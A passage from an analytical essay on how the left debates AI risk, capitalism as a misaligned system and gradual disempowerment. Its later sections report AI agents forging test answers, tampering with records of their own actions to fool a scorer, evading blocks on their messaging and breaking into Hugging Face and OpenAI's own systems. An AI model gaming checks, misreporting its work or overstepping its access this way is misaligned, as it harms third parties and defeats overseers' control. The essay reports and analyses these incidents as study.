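Lovely's 2026 book, *Obsolete*, relies less on the slogan. According to Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he now asks readers to think of AGI as a machine that produces labour itself, where earlier machines produced goods. He divides the debate into worriers, who think AGI is possible and probably catastrophic, accelerationists, who want it as soon as possible, and critics such as Bender, who doubt that it is possible. Worriers and critics both want to restrain the industry, while critics and accelerationists both think that hypothetical catastrophes should not determine policy. Lovely calls himself a *reformer*. He thinks that a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide and an AGI that threatens a country's security both result from competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability.

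Problems with the same causes may need different remedies. A rule that kept teenagers away from chatbots would not stop a swarm of AI agents, but a rule requiring companies to report what went wrong in their tests might help with both.

After Coxon's resignation, the socialist science writer Leigh Phillips took up the argument in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). He concedes to the sceptics that Silicon Valley spent fortunes on cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, and that the world has survived many predicted dooms, including a particle collider creating a black hole that would swallow the Earth. But he reminds readers that the wolf in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" is real in the end, and that the false alarms matter because they leave the villagers unprepared for it.

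Phillips lists Y2K among his examples of false alarms, and this example helps him more than he claims. Y2K was the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000 because they stored years as two digits. The fault was real, and programmers spent years repairing it. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, its absence alone doesn't show whether it was impossible or people prevented it.

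Phillips's main reply to the charge of self-interest is that many of those raising the alarm do not work for AI companies. He cites Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the banking system, and the British government's AI Security Institute, which has turned from ethical questions towards cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Neither gains from a higher share price at Anthropic, but the institute is not independent of the industry, since it has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Bailey was talking about banks, not extinction. Phillips accepts this, and says that a reader can find human extinction implausible and still conclude that AI is far more dangerous than the sceptics allow. His evidence supports that conclusion much better than it supports Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent.

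### Ownership as the whole question

The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, does not object to the technology itself. In May 2026 it published *Socialism AI answers the New York Times*, a reply to Michelle Goldberg's column about students who booed speakers for praising AI. The movement's own chatbot, Socialism AI, generated the text, which fits its message that workers can use AI just as employers can.

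The site's position comes from Trotsky, who wrote in 1926 that machines strangle wage-earners but that wage-earners can be free only through machines. On this view, AI that can do most jobs could reduce everyone's working hours to very little, and it leads to mass unemployment only because shareholders own it. The site therefore rejects Goldberg's preferred model, in which Nordic unions bargain over how employers introduce AI, because it sees this as negotiating the terms on which workers lose their jobs. It also rejects a moratorium on data centres, on the grounds that this would not restore any lost jobs or take anything from the rich. It calls for an end to layoffs caused by AI, a shorter working week at full pay, workers' control over new technology, and public ownership of the large technology companies.

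Alex Williams, a political scientist who has long argued for a left-wing programme of full automation, holds a milder version of the same view. In AlgorithmWatch's *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, he says that the people would have to control the technology, presumably through the state or an international body. According to the article, this would not be new in Europe, where states controlled radio and television from the 1920s until the late 1980s.

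The ownership view takes for granted that owners control an AI as they control a television station. A station broadcasts what its controllers choose, so it makes sense to ask only who they are. But a runaway AI would be out of its owners' control, whoever they were. A workers' council that inherited OpenAI's agents the day after the Hugging Face break-in would still have had to find out why they attacked. With no investors to satisfy, the council might have been more willing to switch them off, which is a real argument for public ownership. Neither Williams nor the World Socialist Web Site makes that argument, because they are thinking about jobs.

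### Whether socialism can take over AI as it is

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, argues that socialists have spent a century mistakenly treating technology as a neutral tool that better institutions can use. His essay *Socialism After AI*, in The Ideas Letter, criticizes Aaron Benanav, who has worked out an unusually detailed plan for a socialist economy.

Benanav thinks that any economy with a single measure of success will sacrifice whatever that measure leaves out, as capitalism does when it maximises profit and Soviet planning did when it maximised output. In his alternative, people would receive credits to spend on themselves, while firms would use a separate currency of points that they could only invest. Elected investment boards would distribute the points, weighing several goals such as free time, care and the environment without reducing them to one number. An open statistical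 system would show the boards the consequences of each choice, such as how many homes the country could still build if it shortened the working week. A publicly funded "free sector" of artists and social movements would try out new ways of living and suggest new goals.

In AI safety terms, Benanav is trying to fix a badly chosen objective by replacing it with several goals that voters can revise. Morozov doubts that this is enough, because the plan assumes that people decide what they value before directing technology towards it, whereas AI changes what people value as they use it. Nobody voted on whether chatting to machines should become part of daily life, or on what it would do to teaching and friendship. People are forming their opinions about these changes by living with the machines, so no board could judge them from a neutral position.

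Morozov also argues that capitalism is built into existing AI. He draws on Marcuse and on David Noble, a historian of automation in American factories. Noble found that when there was more than one way to automate a job, employers chose the one that moved knowledge from workers to managers, even if it was less efficient. Morozov sees similar choices in a language model that companies train on text they took cheaply, run in distant data centres and rent out through a chat window that encourages attachment. Even if a democratic board required such a model to be fair and save energy, he argues, people would still feel that it had been designed without consulting them. He compares this with AI companies' clumsy attempts to make image generators produce diverse pictures, which the public mocked.

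Morozov wants many experiments rather than one plan. A city might keep an open model, trained on its public documents, for schools and clinics to use under rules that residents set. Archivists might build one for an endangered language. People would keep the experiments that enlarged their abilities and abandon the rest.

This is attractive for small models, but it has two weaknesses. Somebody must decide how much computing power the city and the archivists each get, which is the job Benanav gave to his investment boards. Morozov's method of trial and error also assumes that people survive the errors and can undo them. If a powerful system could escape human control, some experiments would need advance permission from a central authority that could refuse it, and Morozov wants to get away from that kind of authority. He writes about AI as something that reshapes its users, and leaves aside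 the possibility that it might act against them.

### The charge that the left has neglected AI

In February 2026 Kagan-Kans accused left-wing intellectuals of refusing to engage with AI. He quoted The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, all of which had described chatbots as systems that merely predict or rearrange words. He thought that such descriptions relied mostly on the word "merely" to dismiss the technology. Conservatives used to argue in a similar way, citing carbon dioxide's 0.04 per cent share of the atmosphere as if it proved that the gas could not warm the planet. A system may need some internal model of the world to predict the next word well across millions of different texts, even though the task sounds trivial. Newer systems are also trained to give answers that people prefer and to work through problems in steps.

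He suggests that the left hears mostly from sceptics because left-wing readers tend to trust academics. Researchers who expected fast progress went to work for companies, which had the computers they needed, while the doubters stayed at universities. As a result, industry probably became too optimistic and academia too pessimistic. As an example of where this pessimism leads, he cites an n+1 article from autumn 2025, which said that progress was already slowing and would stall, a few weeks before companies released three much stronger models. People who believe AI is a bubble that will burst by itself also have no reason to prepare for it.

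Several writers on the left replied. Gita Jackson, a co-owner of the site Aftermath, argued there in *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited* that leftists love high-speed trains and mRNA vaccines, and that they judge AI by whether it improves their lives. Jackson also defended the sceptics' view of AI, writing that a simple sum done billions of times is still only a sum, and that chatbots often fail to count the Rs in "strawberry". The first point would apply equally to brain cells, which are also simple individually. The second shows that these systems fail in odd places, but a program that miscounts letters may still be good at finding a hole in a company's security.

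Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, disputes the premise in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, arguing that most Americans already agree with the left about AI. Polls show more concern than enthusiasm, local coalitions have blocked data centres, and the public cheered when Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He thinks left-wing criticism of AI's effects on jobs, energy and artists drove much of this opposition, although he admits that AI companies' chief executives helped by announcing that they meant to automate everyone's work.

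Merchant and Kagan-Kans are mostly talking about different people. Merchant describes campaigns and strikes, while Kagan-Kans describes magazines and professors. A movement can win fights over data centres even if writers in its magazines misjudge what the data centres produce. Kagan-Kans chose his quotations to make a point, so they do not show how common the view is. But Catherine Bracy, who leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups working on AI in California, confirms that it is widespread among her colleagues. In *The Critics are Right*, she mostly sides with Kagan-Kans and credits much of the public's hostility to the industry's own behaviour. She writes that the right talks to people about their children, their marriages and what it means to be human, while the left offers them "algorithmic bias". A New York Times column, *The left need sharper AI politics*, was harsher,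 calling the left's discourse a set of "irritable mental gestures in search of a consistent theme".

The complaint also applies to some years better than others. Jacobin put Lovely's article on its cover in 2024, and in July 2025 its *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat* warned readers not to dismiss predictions of mass job losses as hype just because the companies profited from making them.

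### Elected progressives and the unions in 2026

Politicians responded faster than intellectuals. At the end of 2025, The Nation (2025) described a Democratic Party split between economic populists who wanted to restrain the AI industry and leaders who were ready to serve it. New York's legislature had passed an AI safety bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul had just replaced its text with wording that technology companies preferred. Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, was already complaining that Congress hardly discussed AI.

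In September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a progressive congressman from Texas, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Casar was convinced by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares used to struggle to get meetings in Congress, but when he went to see one representative after Coxon resigned, about six others came through the room, asking how much time they had and what they should do.

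In a poll by the Democratic analyst David Shor, 64 per cent of voters also thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance. The politicians who acted first were therefore not simply responding to voters' top priorities.

By November some progressives were demanding a halt. After Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving, the Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wrote that Congress should pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Sanders cited Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. The same month Public Citizen, a long-established consumer group, and three other organisations asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies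 from developing new models. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* describes a complaint that treats the risk of catastrophe as a public nuisance, the legal term for something that endangers or disturbs the public. One plaintiff campaigns for children's safety online, and its chief executive treated chatbots that push children towards suicide and systems that nobody can control as parts of one problem, which is close to what Lovely means by reform.

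Trade unions have been more cautious. They have mostly treated AI as a matter between workers and employers, which doesn't require them to believe in runaway AI. Hollywood unions struck to limit how studios could use it, and labour groups in California have backed a "No Robo Bosses" bill on how managers may use it. Australia's union federation made an agreement with Microsoft, which the World Socialist Web Site condemned as a way to persuade workers to accept losing their jobs.

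Some union leaders seem to want to go further. Lovely's book points out that in 2024 the Service Employees International Union was on the same side as Elon Musk, and against Nancy Pelosi, over a California bill to prevent AI catastrophes. On 15 September 2026 Liz Shuler, who heads the main American union federation, and Randi Weingarten, who heads a teachers' union, appeared at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington with Sanders and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser. World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026), the fullest attack on their presence there, calls it an alliance between the union bureaucracy and the fascist right. Appearing with Sanders does not mean they endorse his ban, and unions whose members build data centres have an obvious reason to hesitate. The caption to Phillips's article in Jacobin asks readers not to treat such workers as class traitors,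 and expresses hope that union power and state regulation can put pressure on the industry from two sides.

### Seeking allies among people who fear AI

The day before the assembly, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon himself was due to join Sanders and Bannon there. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, had laid the groundwork for this alliance early in the year by inviting people from across what it called the "Bernie-to-Bannon" spectrum to New Orleans. Bracy went, and had never met 97 per cent of the people there, who included religious leaders and a mother whose child had died after an encounter with a chatbot. In two days the group wrote a joint declaration on corporate power and the protection of the family. Bracy came away wanting the left to build on it, though she complains that AI safety groups seem to save their harshest criticism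 for progressives.

Some people on the safety side have reached a similar conclusion. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a small technical community was wrong to sound the alarm before it had a broad coalition to turn people's anger into political action. It also expresses doubt that many people will march for a demand as hedged as asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does.

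Unemployment might bring supporters to the campaign for a lasting ban on advanced AI. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne had proposed that campaigners use accidents as warning shots. Sterri and Skjelbred find serious problems with that idea and propose that unrest over automation could win the ban instead. Their proposal is attractive because people who have lost their jobs don't need to understand the intelligence explosion to protest.

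The plan has its own difficulties. A call-centre worker wants to get rid of the software that took her job, which is far weaker than any AI that could threaten humanity. A government could satisfy her with a generous income or a law protecting call centres, and leave the research laboratories alone. Timing is another problem, because workers have power over governments partly because the economy needs them, and the more jobs AI takes, the less a strike will disrupt. Unrest would have to become strong enough to win a ban while AI was still too weak to replace most of the protesters.

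### Where the camps really part

Much of this dispute is about how capable AI is. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, suggested to Merchant in an interview that if companies are only using AI as an excuse for layoffs they wanted anyway, and the technology then fails, the problem would probably end fairly quickly. He also noted that Amodei and Altman were predicting worse effects on jobs than some people on the left were. Bracy thinks the left doesn't need to settle whether AGI is near, because AI is already changing society either way. The left can campaign against workplace surveillance on that basis, but the case for banning superintelligence depends on whether anyone can build it, and how soon.

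Evidence can at least bear on this question. Sceptics wrongly predicted that progress would stall in late 2025, and an attack by some 1,200 agents on another company is hard to describe as autocomplete. Sceptics can still say, so far correctly, that the agents fell far short of what it would take to kill everyone.

Evidence of that kind will not settle whether socialists should work with industry insiders. The World Socialist Web Site says AI may soon do most jobs, and it rejects any alliance that leaves ownership unchanged. Bracy wants to work with insiders and takes no position on how powerful AI will become. In *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (International Viewpoint, 2026), the socialist writer Dan La Botz compares the argument to the 1950s debate over nuclear energy, in which, as with AI, some of the people who knew most about the danger had helped to create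 it.

Those who refuse reasonably worry that if former employees of AI companies define the problem, the solution may be better-run AI companies, and that a movement that needs Bannon's supporters may find it awkward to talk about immigrants or unions. Those who accept can answer that Coxon knows things about Anthropic that no professor does, and that Congress will not ban anything without votes from the right. But people can believe an insider's testimony without adopting his programme. The groups suing in San Francisco, for example, quote AI executives and employees at length as evidence against the companies.

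## Whether calling capitalism misaligned leaves a separate danger from AI

Socialists who disagree about superintelligence often agree that capitalism is already misaligned. On this view, companies pursue profit well past the point where it harms people, and nobody manages to stop them even though everyone can see it happening. People who accept this draw four different conclusions about AI. Some think the danger from AI is imaginary, and others think it is real but is only corporate danger under a new name. Still others treat the record of corporations as a warning about AI, or think the two dangers make each other worse.

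### What follows from the likeness

The likeness between capitalism and runaway AI does not show that the danger from AI is imaginary. As Alexander argued using the example of black holes, resembling something real does not make a thing unreal. To reach that conclusion, a critic needs a premise about AI itself, such as that no program will ever carry out a long plan against people who are trying to stop it. The comparison with capitalism would then be unnecessary, because the argument would work just as well if capitalism were perfect.

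A critic who concludes that AI risk is merely corporate risk has to assume that someone in the company either wanted whatever its AI does or could have prevented it. This assumption is true of much existing harm. When a landlord's software raises the rent, for example, the landlord wanted a higher rent. If the assumption were always true, a government that controlled the AI companies would control their AI. It would be false if an AI could do things that its company neither wants nor knows how to stop, and only evidence about AI systems can settle whether that happens.

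Treating corporations as a precedent for runaway AI requires fewer assumptions. If capitalism is a system of the kind people fear, it follows that such systems can exist and that intelligent people can put up with one. The stronger claim, that AI is more likely to go wrong than one would otherwise think, also requires that companies and AI systems go wrong for the same reason.

There is some evidence that capitalism and AI can go wrong in the same way. *Aligned to Whom*, an essay on capitalism and AI, describes a 2016 experiment in which OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game for points. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, often on fire, without finishing the race. It scored about a fifth more than human players. The essay compares this with the oil tanker Exxon Valdez, which spilled eleven million gallons into an Alaskan sound in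 1989. Because the clean-up counted as economic activity, the spill raised American GDP by nearly two billion dollars. In both cases people had chosen a number to stand in for something they wanted, and the number rose even though they didn't get it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

A shared cause makes evidence about companies relevant to AI, but some differences make AI more dangerous than companies and others make it less so. Companies consist of people who can refuse an order. But engineers can run an AI a thousand times in a laboratory and change it between runs, which nobody can do with a company like Exxon.

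Two dangers can exist together without either making the other worse, so anyone who claims that the dangers of capitalism and AI compound has to show a link between them. For example, suppose that a new AI model does something dangerous in one test out of ten, and that the company misses half of these cases. Dangerous behaviour then goes undetected in one test out of twenty. If commercial pressure doubles both the rate of dangerous behaviour and the share that the company misses, it goes undetected in one test out of five, which is four times as often.

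### A company that met its target

*The Capitalist Alignment Problem* uses the painkiller OxyContin to argue that capitalism resembles a misaligned AI. In the 1990s the drug company Purdue Pharma persuaded American regulators to approve OxyContin, then marketed it aggressively while playing down how addictive it was. Purdue got the sales it wanted and kept promoting the drug as evidence of addiction accumulated. Over the next two decades hundreds of thousands of Americans died of opioid overdoses, though OxyContin was only one of the drugs involved.

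Purdue could not have done this alone. Doctors had to keep prescribing the pills, and pharmacies had to keep selling them to the same patients year after year. McKinsey, the consulting firm that Chiang compared with AI, suggested that Purdue pay distributors a rebate for each customer who overdosed. None of these people had to conspire, because each had a reason to help sell something that customers would pay for. The likeness claim is at least right that a system can do enormous damage while most of the people in it do roughly what their jobs reward, and that it can continue for years after they know about the damage.

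Purdue's case fits the paper-clip story less neatly, however, because the company and some of its executives pleaded guilty to crimes, so they were breaking the rules of capitalism as well as following its incentives. They also eventually faced legal consequences. Purdue went bankrupt, and the company and its owners, the Sackler family, agreed to pay about $7 billion. The essay also does not advocate replacing markets. It describes how thieves in the Soviet Union often stole windscreen wipers, which were hard to replace because planners could not work out how many sp

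are ones to make, and it favours an economy with an alignment problem over one that cannot do that calculation.

*Aligned to Whom* disputes the claim that capitalism is misaligned. It describes capitalism as one of the most precisely aligned systems people have ever built, but aligned to capital. It cites the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote approvingly in 1970 that the only social responsibility of business was to increase its profits.

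Weber makes a less sweeping version of this claim, that production for profit follows purchasing power rather than need. On this view, the baker who stopped making cheap loaves to make wedding cakes served the market well, even if her poorer neighbours went without bread.

OxyContin is also an awkward case for this view, because many of the victims were customers. One reader of *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* replied that the drug industry had been, if anything, too well aligned with what people wanted to buy, and that the problem was what they wanted. But Purdue had misled doctors about addiction, so patients' purchases were poor evidence of what they would have wanted had they known the facts.

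Comparing capitalism to AI suggests different dangers from AI depending on what is wrong with capitalism. If nobody is steering capitalism, it resembles Musk's strawberry picker. If it faithfully serves whoever has money, it resembles the obedient AI that Chiang imagined at ExxonMobil, and the comparison gives people more reason to fear AI's owners than to fear losing control of AI.

*Aligned to Whom* then gives two main reasons why such a system ever did anything for people without much money. Sometimes rich and poor had the same interests. A mill owner who paid for drains to protect himself from cholera, for example, also protected his workers. More often, people who had been left out organised until refusing them was worse for the powerful than giving in, which is how most of them got the vote and the shorter working day. Both reasons depend on the powerful having to live with everyone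 else and needing something from them.

### If nobody needs people any more

AI could end that need. This possibility is the basis of the best-developed argument that corporate power and AI compound each other, made in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

The paper begins by partly rejecting the claim that capitalism resembles a runaway AI. It holds that economies, states and cultures currently give people a fair amount of what they want, though it takes no position on whether these systems are just. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The paper suggests that people may have even more influence because these systems can't run without them. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state run without people.

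Their economic argument resembles Alexander's about the coffee plantation, which treats people tolerably because it needs them as workers and customers. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, so people could move to other work. A sufficiently capable AI could do that other work too. Firms that kept people in charge of decisions would then lose business to firms that did not. Students who expected AI to take over accountancy would stop studying it, leaving employers with fewer human accountants and more reason to use AI.

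People could lose influence even as they grow richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and workers receive 60 of them. Automation raises output to 1,000, and workers now receive 100. They can buy more than before, but their spending has fallen from 60 per cent of firms' income to 10 per cent, so firms have much less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. It becomes *absolute* if the owners of data centres outbid people for land and electricity. The workers' 100 units might then buy less food and housing than their 60 once did.

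The state similarly depends on its citizens. Rulers who needed taxes, soldiers and educated workers had a reason to grant schools and political rights in return. A government that can live off oil depends less on its people and often listens to them less. Butterick notes that income and payroll taxes supplied 84 per cent of American federal revenue in 2023, and worries that mass unemployment would leave the government short of money. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about a government that has enough money because it taxes AI profits instead. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but a ruler who has replaced them with machines no longer has to worry about that.

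Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have always needed people to believe and repeat them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology alive by passing it to each other. A small example in the paper is Sydney, a moody and hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and later models from other companies could fall into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because it was easy for models to reproduce.

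These systems may fail to keep each other in check, because each repair relies more on another part of society that AI is also weakening. If people lost their wages to AI, for example, the government could tax the companies that gained from automation and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on their work. Citizens could demand stronger democratic controls over the government, but they would form their opinions in a culture that AI increasingly produced. The companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

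This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked and markets went on serving purchasing power as faithfully as *Aligned to Whom* says they do now. Most people would have less purchasing power. Butterick gives the example of a tomato harvester that worked as intended but that only large Californian growers could afford. It reduced the number of growers from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973 and eliminated some 32,000 jobs.

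Where companies already profit from harm, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to pursue that profit more effectively. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* adds that companies have had to act through people, whose consciences sometimes limited what the companies did. The OxyContin case suggests that this limit was weak, and engineers might train an AI to refuse more reliably than McKinsey's consultants did. Still, a pharmacist can decide for herself to refuse, while a company buying an AI may be able to choose one that won't.

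### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose their influence. That assumption is substantial, because a financial crash or a war could cut off the money and chips that progress requires, and mass unemployment might help cause either. If progress stopped when AI could do half of all jobs, employers would still need people for the other half. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion. The danger therefore depends on AI getting most of the way to full automation, and people who looked to their wages for a warning would not see one until late in the process.

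Another objection is that people have protections besides their usefulness. Pensioners in rich democracies do no paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. A defender of the paper can answer that pensioners have working children and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil. But the reply about Norway partly supports the objection, because it implies that institutions built while a state needed its people can outlast that need. Nobody knows whether such institutions would survive if people also lost every other kind of leverage.

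If AI systems obey their owners, some people remain in control, and the scenario is one of a few owners ruling everyone else. The paper replies that owners who insist on understanding each decision will lose to those who let AI decide. It cites an argument that owning capital is no protection in times of rapid growth, because England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were also people, so the example doesn't show that everyone would lose. To show that, the paper needs AI systems to end up directing resources that no human can take back, which is much closer to the ordinary fear of losing control than "gradual" suggests.

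These objections don't refute the weaker conclusion that AI could take away much of the leverage most people have over companies and governments. Butterick quotes an unnamed AI chief executive who shares this worry and says that democracy relies on the average person having leverage through creating economic value. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and reserving some decisions for people, but they expect such rules to be stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

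### The break-in at Hugging Face

*Gradual Disempowerment* forecasts the effects of AI that does what its owners ask. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to use, without anyone asking them to. An *agent* is an AI model that can use tools to carry out a task over many steps without waiting for a person.

According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could attack software. It had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers, since they would have hidden what the models could do, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible.

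Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages through an internal service for downloading software. The non-profit evaluator METR investigated with Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents worked out how to forge the answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that its automatic scorer would also check how they got their answers, so they tried to trick the scorer, partly by tampering with records of their own actions. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

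As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were guarding against. The agents could have submitted their forged answers on the first night without breaking into another company.

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR thinks that understanding the scorer mattered more. METR's account is more convincing on this point because its investigators studied the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. But they had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the material. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from what it notes in the text.

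### Two explanations of the same event

One way to understand the break-in is that the agents were pursuing a passing score, an aim their makers had not intended. OpenAI was testing whether they could discover security flaws. It later found that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and received the reward. Another agent had to give a social-media post a particular time. The page had no control for this, so the agent took over the machine and changed the time that way. Such intrusions became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model.

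This explains details that carelessness alone would not. The tasks that no model had solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to join in. When OpenAI blocked the agents' earlier way of leaving messages at the start of July, they found another within days. The boat in the lagoon showed the same kind of behaviour ten years earlier, but this case involved other people's property.

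The break-in also looks like corporate negligence. In May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test, but they advised that it did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down the software service, and the next day staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these as warnings the company failed to act on.

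Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. It found no evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and notes that the company has not published the instructions it gave the agents.

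OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In its later experiments, models attacked systems outside the test less than a hundredth as often when they had the instructions and software that customers get. If these claims are correct, fairly ordinary precautions might have prevented the incident, which is reassuring about AI but makes OpenAI's failure to take them harder to excuse. But these are OpenAI's own claims, and the monitoring reads what agents write as they reason, so it would be less useful against agents that learned to keep their plans out of that text.

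The unintended aim explains why the agents attacked, and negligence explains why nobody stopped them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions both, describing models that ran with reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their tasks. The two explanations would conflict if someone at OpenAI had told the agents to break in, but nothing in either report suggests this. Running agents with reduced safeguards is negligent only if they might do harm, so a critic cannot call OpenAI negligent and also insist that its agents were harmless.

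Purdue's salespeople sold OxyContin because Purdue paid them to, and Purdue profited. OpenAI, by contrast, gained nothing from the attack and was itself a victim. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model picked up keys that earlier agents had left behind and took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. It is hard to describe these agents as carrying out the company's will. Someone who holds that AI risk is only corporate risk can still say, correctly, that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by stopping the test in June. That reply will hold for as long as companies can notice what their AI is doing and switch it off. OpenAI did shut down the test once it knew, and by 25 July it had stopped using the research model altogether, so the episode fell short of a full loss of control.

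It is harder to say whether the break-in is an example of compounding. A critic of capitalism will suspect that staff let the test continue in June because of commercial haste. The critic may be right, but OpenAI has not explained the decision, and METR's investigation did not cover the company's response. People in public hospitals also ignore alarms, so commercial pressure is not the only possible explanation. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent investigations to examine whether particular training caused an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. To test for compounding, investigators would also have to ask about deadlines and what the developer would have lost by stopping.

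### Whether a language model can have a goal

Some people reject the idea of an unintended aim because they think language models have no aims at all and only produce likely text, one piece at a time. On this view, when an agent found the message board and wrote "OH MY GOD!", it was reproducing how excited people write. Fortune (2026) gave a mild version of the objection soon after the attack, saying that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who studied the intrusion said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

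Butterick's example of the Colorado River offers an answer, although he uses it for a different purpose. The river carved the Grand Canyon without caring about the dirt it carried away. Something can do great damage without wanting to, and the people it could harm have the same reason to worry as if it did.

But the river is too easy an example, because engineers know that water will run downhill and can build accordingly. The psychologist William James drew a more useful distinction in 1890. Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press against a card placed in their way, whereas Romeo, if a wall separates him from Juliet, climbs it or finds a way round. In this sense, a system has a goal if it finds new routes to the same result when something blocks the old one, as OpenAI's agents did repeatedly. The definition leaves open whether they felt anything, and the case for worrying about AI requires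 only the ability to find new routes. Fortune's description is also too simple, since METR found agents that joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. At least one refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious.

A more careful objector can accept all this and say that the agents' goals were too small and brief to matter. Each agent wanted to pass a test. Some deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked, which a machine bent on self-preservation would be unlikely to do. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. The break-in is therefore poor evidence that anything like the strawberry picker exists, with a single goal that never ends and that it will defend against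 everybody.

It does suggest how a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour. In an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot. A reader replied that the explanation might be simple, because a system that tries very hard to finish a task will find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence whoever is judging it. If so, the size of the goal matters less than the effort the system puts into it and the time it has. Companies want agents to work on hard problems for long periods without giving up, and OpenAI calls such persistence valuable in its report. Even in July, the project did not depend on any one agent. The agent that set up the message board passed its work to another, which had the same task and a larger budget.

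## Whether the danger depends on the economic system

The dependence claim is that AI is dangerous mainly because capitalist firms are building it, so it depends on how differently a commercial laboratory and a government one would behave. Anyone who blames commercial haste for OpenAI's failure to stop its test in June 2026 has to ask whether a government laboratory would have stopped it, or let it continue because a minister was waiting for the results.

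Invented numbers can make "mainly" more exact. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent with competing companies building AI, and would be 8 per cent with the best available public institution building it, then capitalism adds 2 points and the claim is false. The claim is true if the public institution would bring the chance below 5 per cent, because capitalism would then account for more than half the danger. Nobody can measure these chances directly, but it is possible to examine the main ways an economic system could affect them: how fast people build AI, how much care they take, what they build it to do, and whether those affected can refuse it.

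### How fast people build AI

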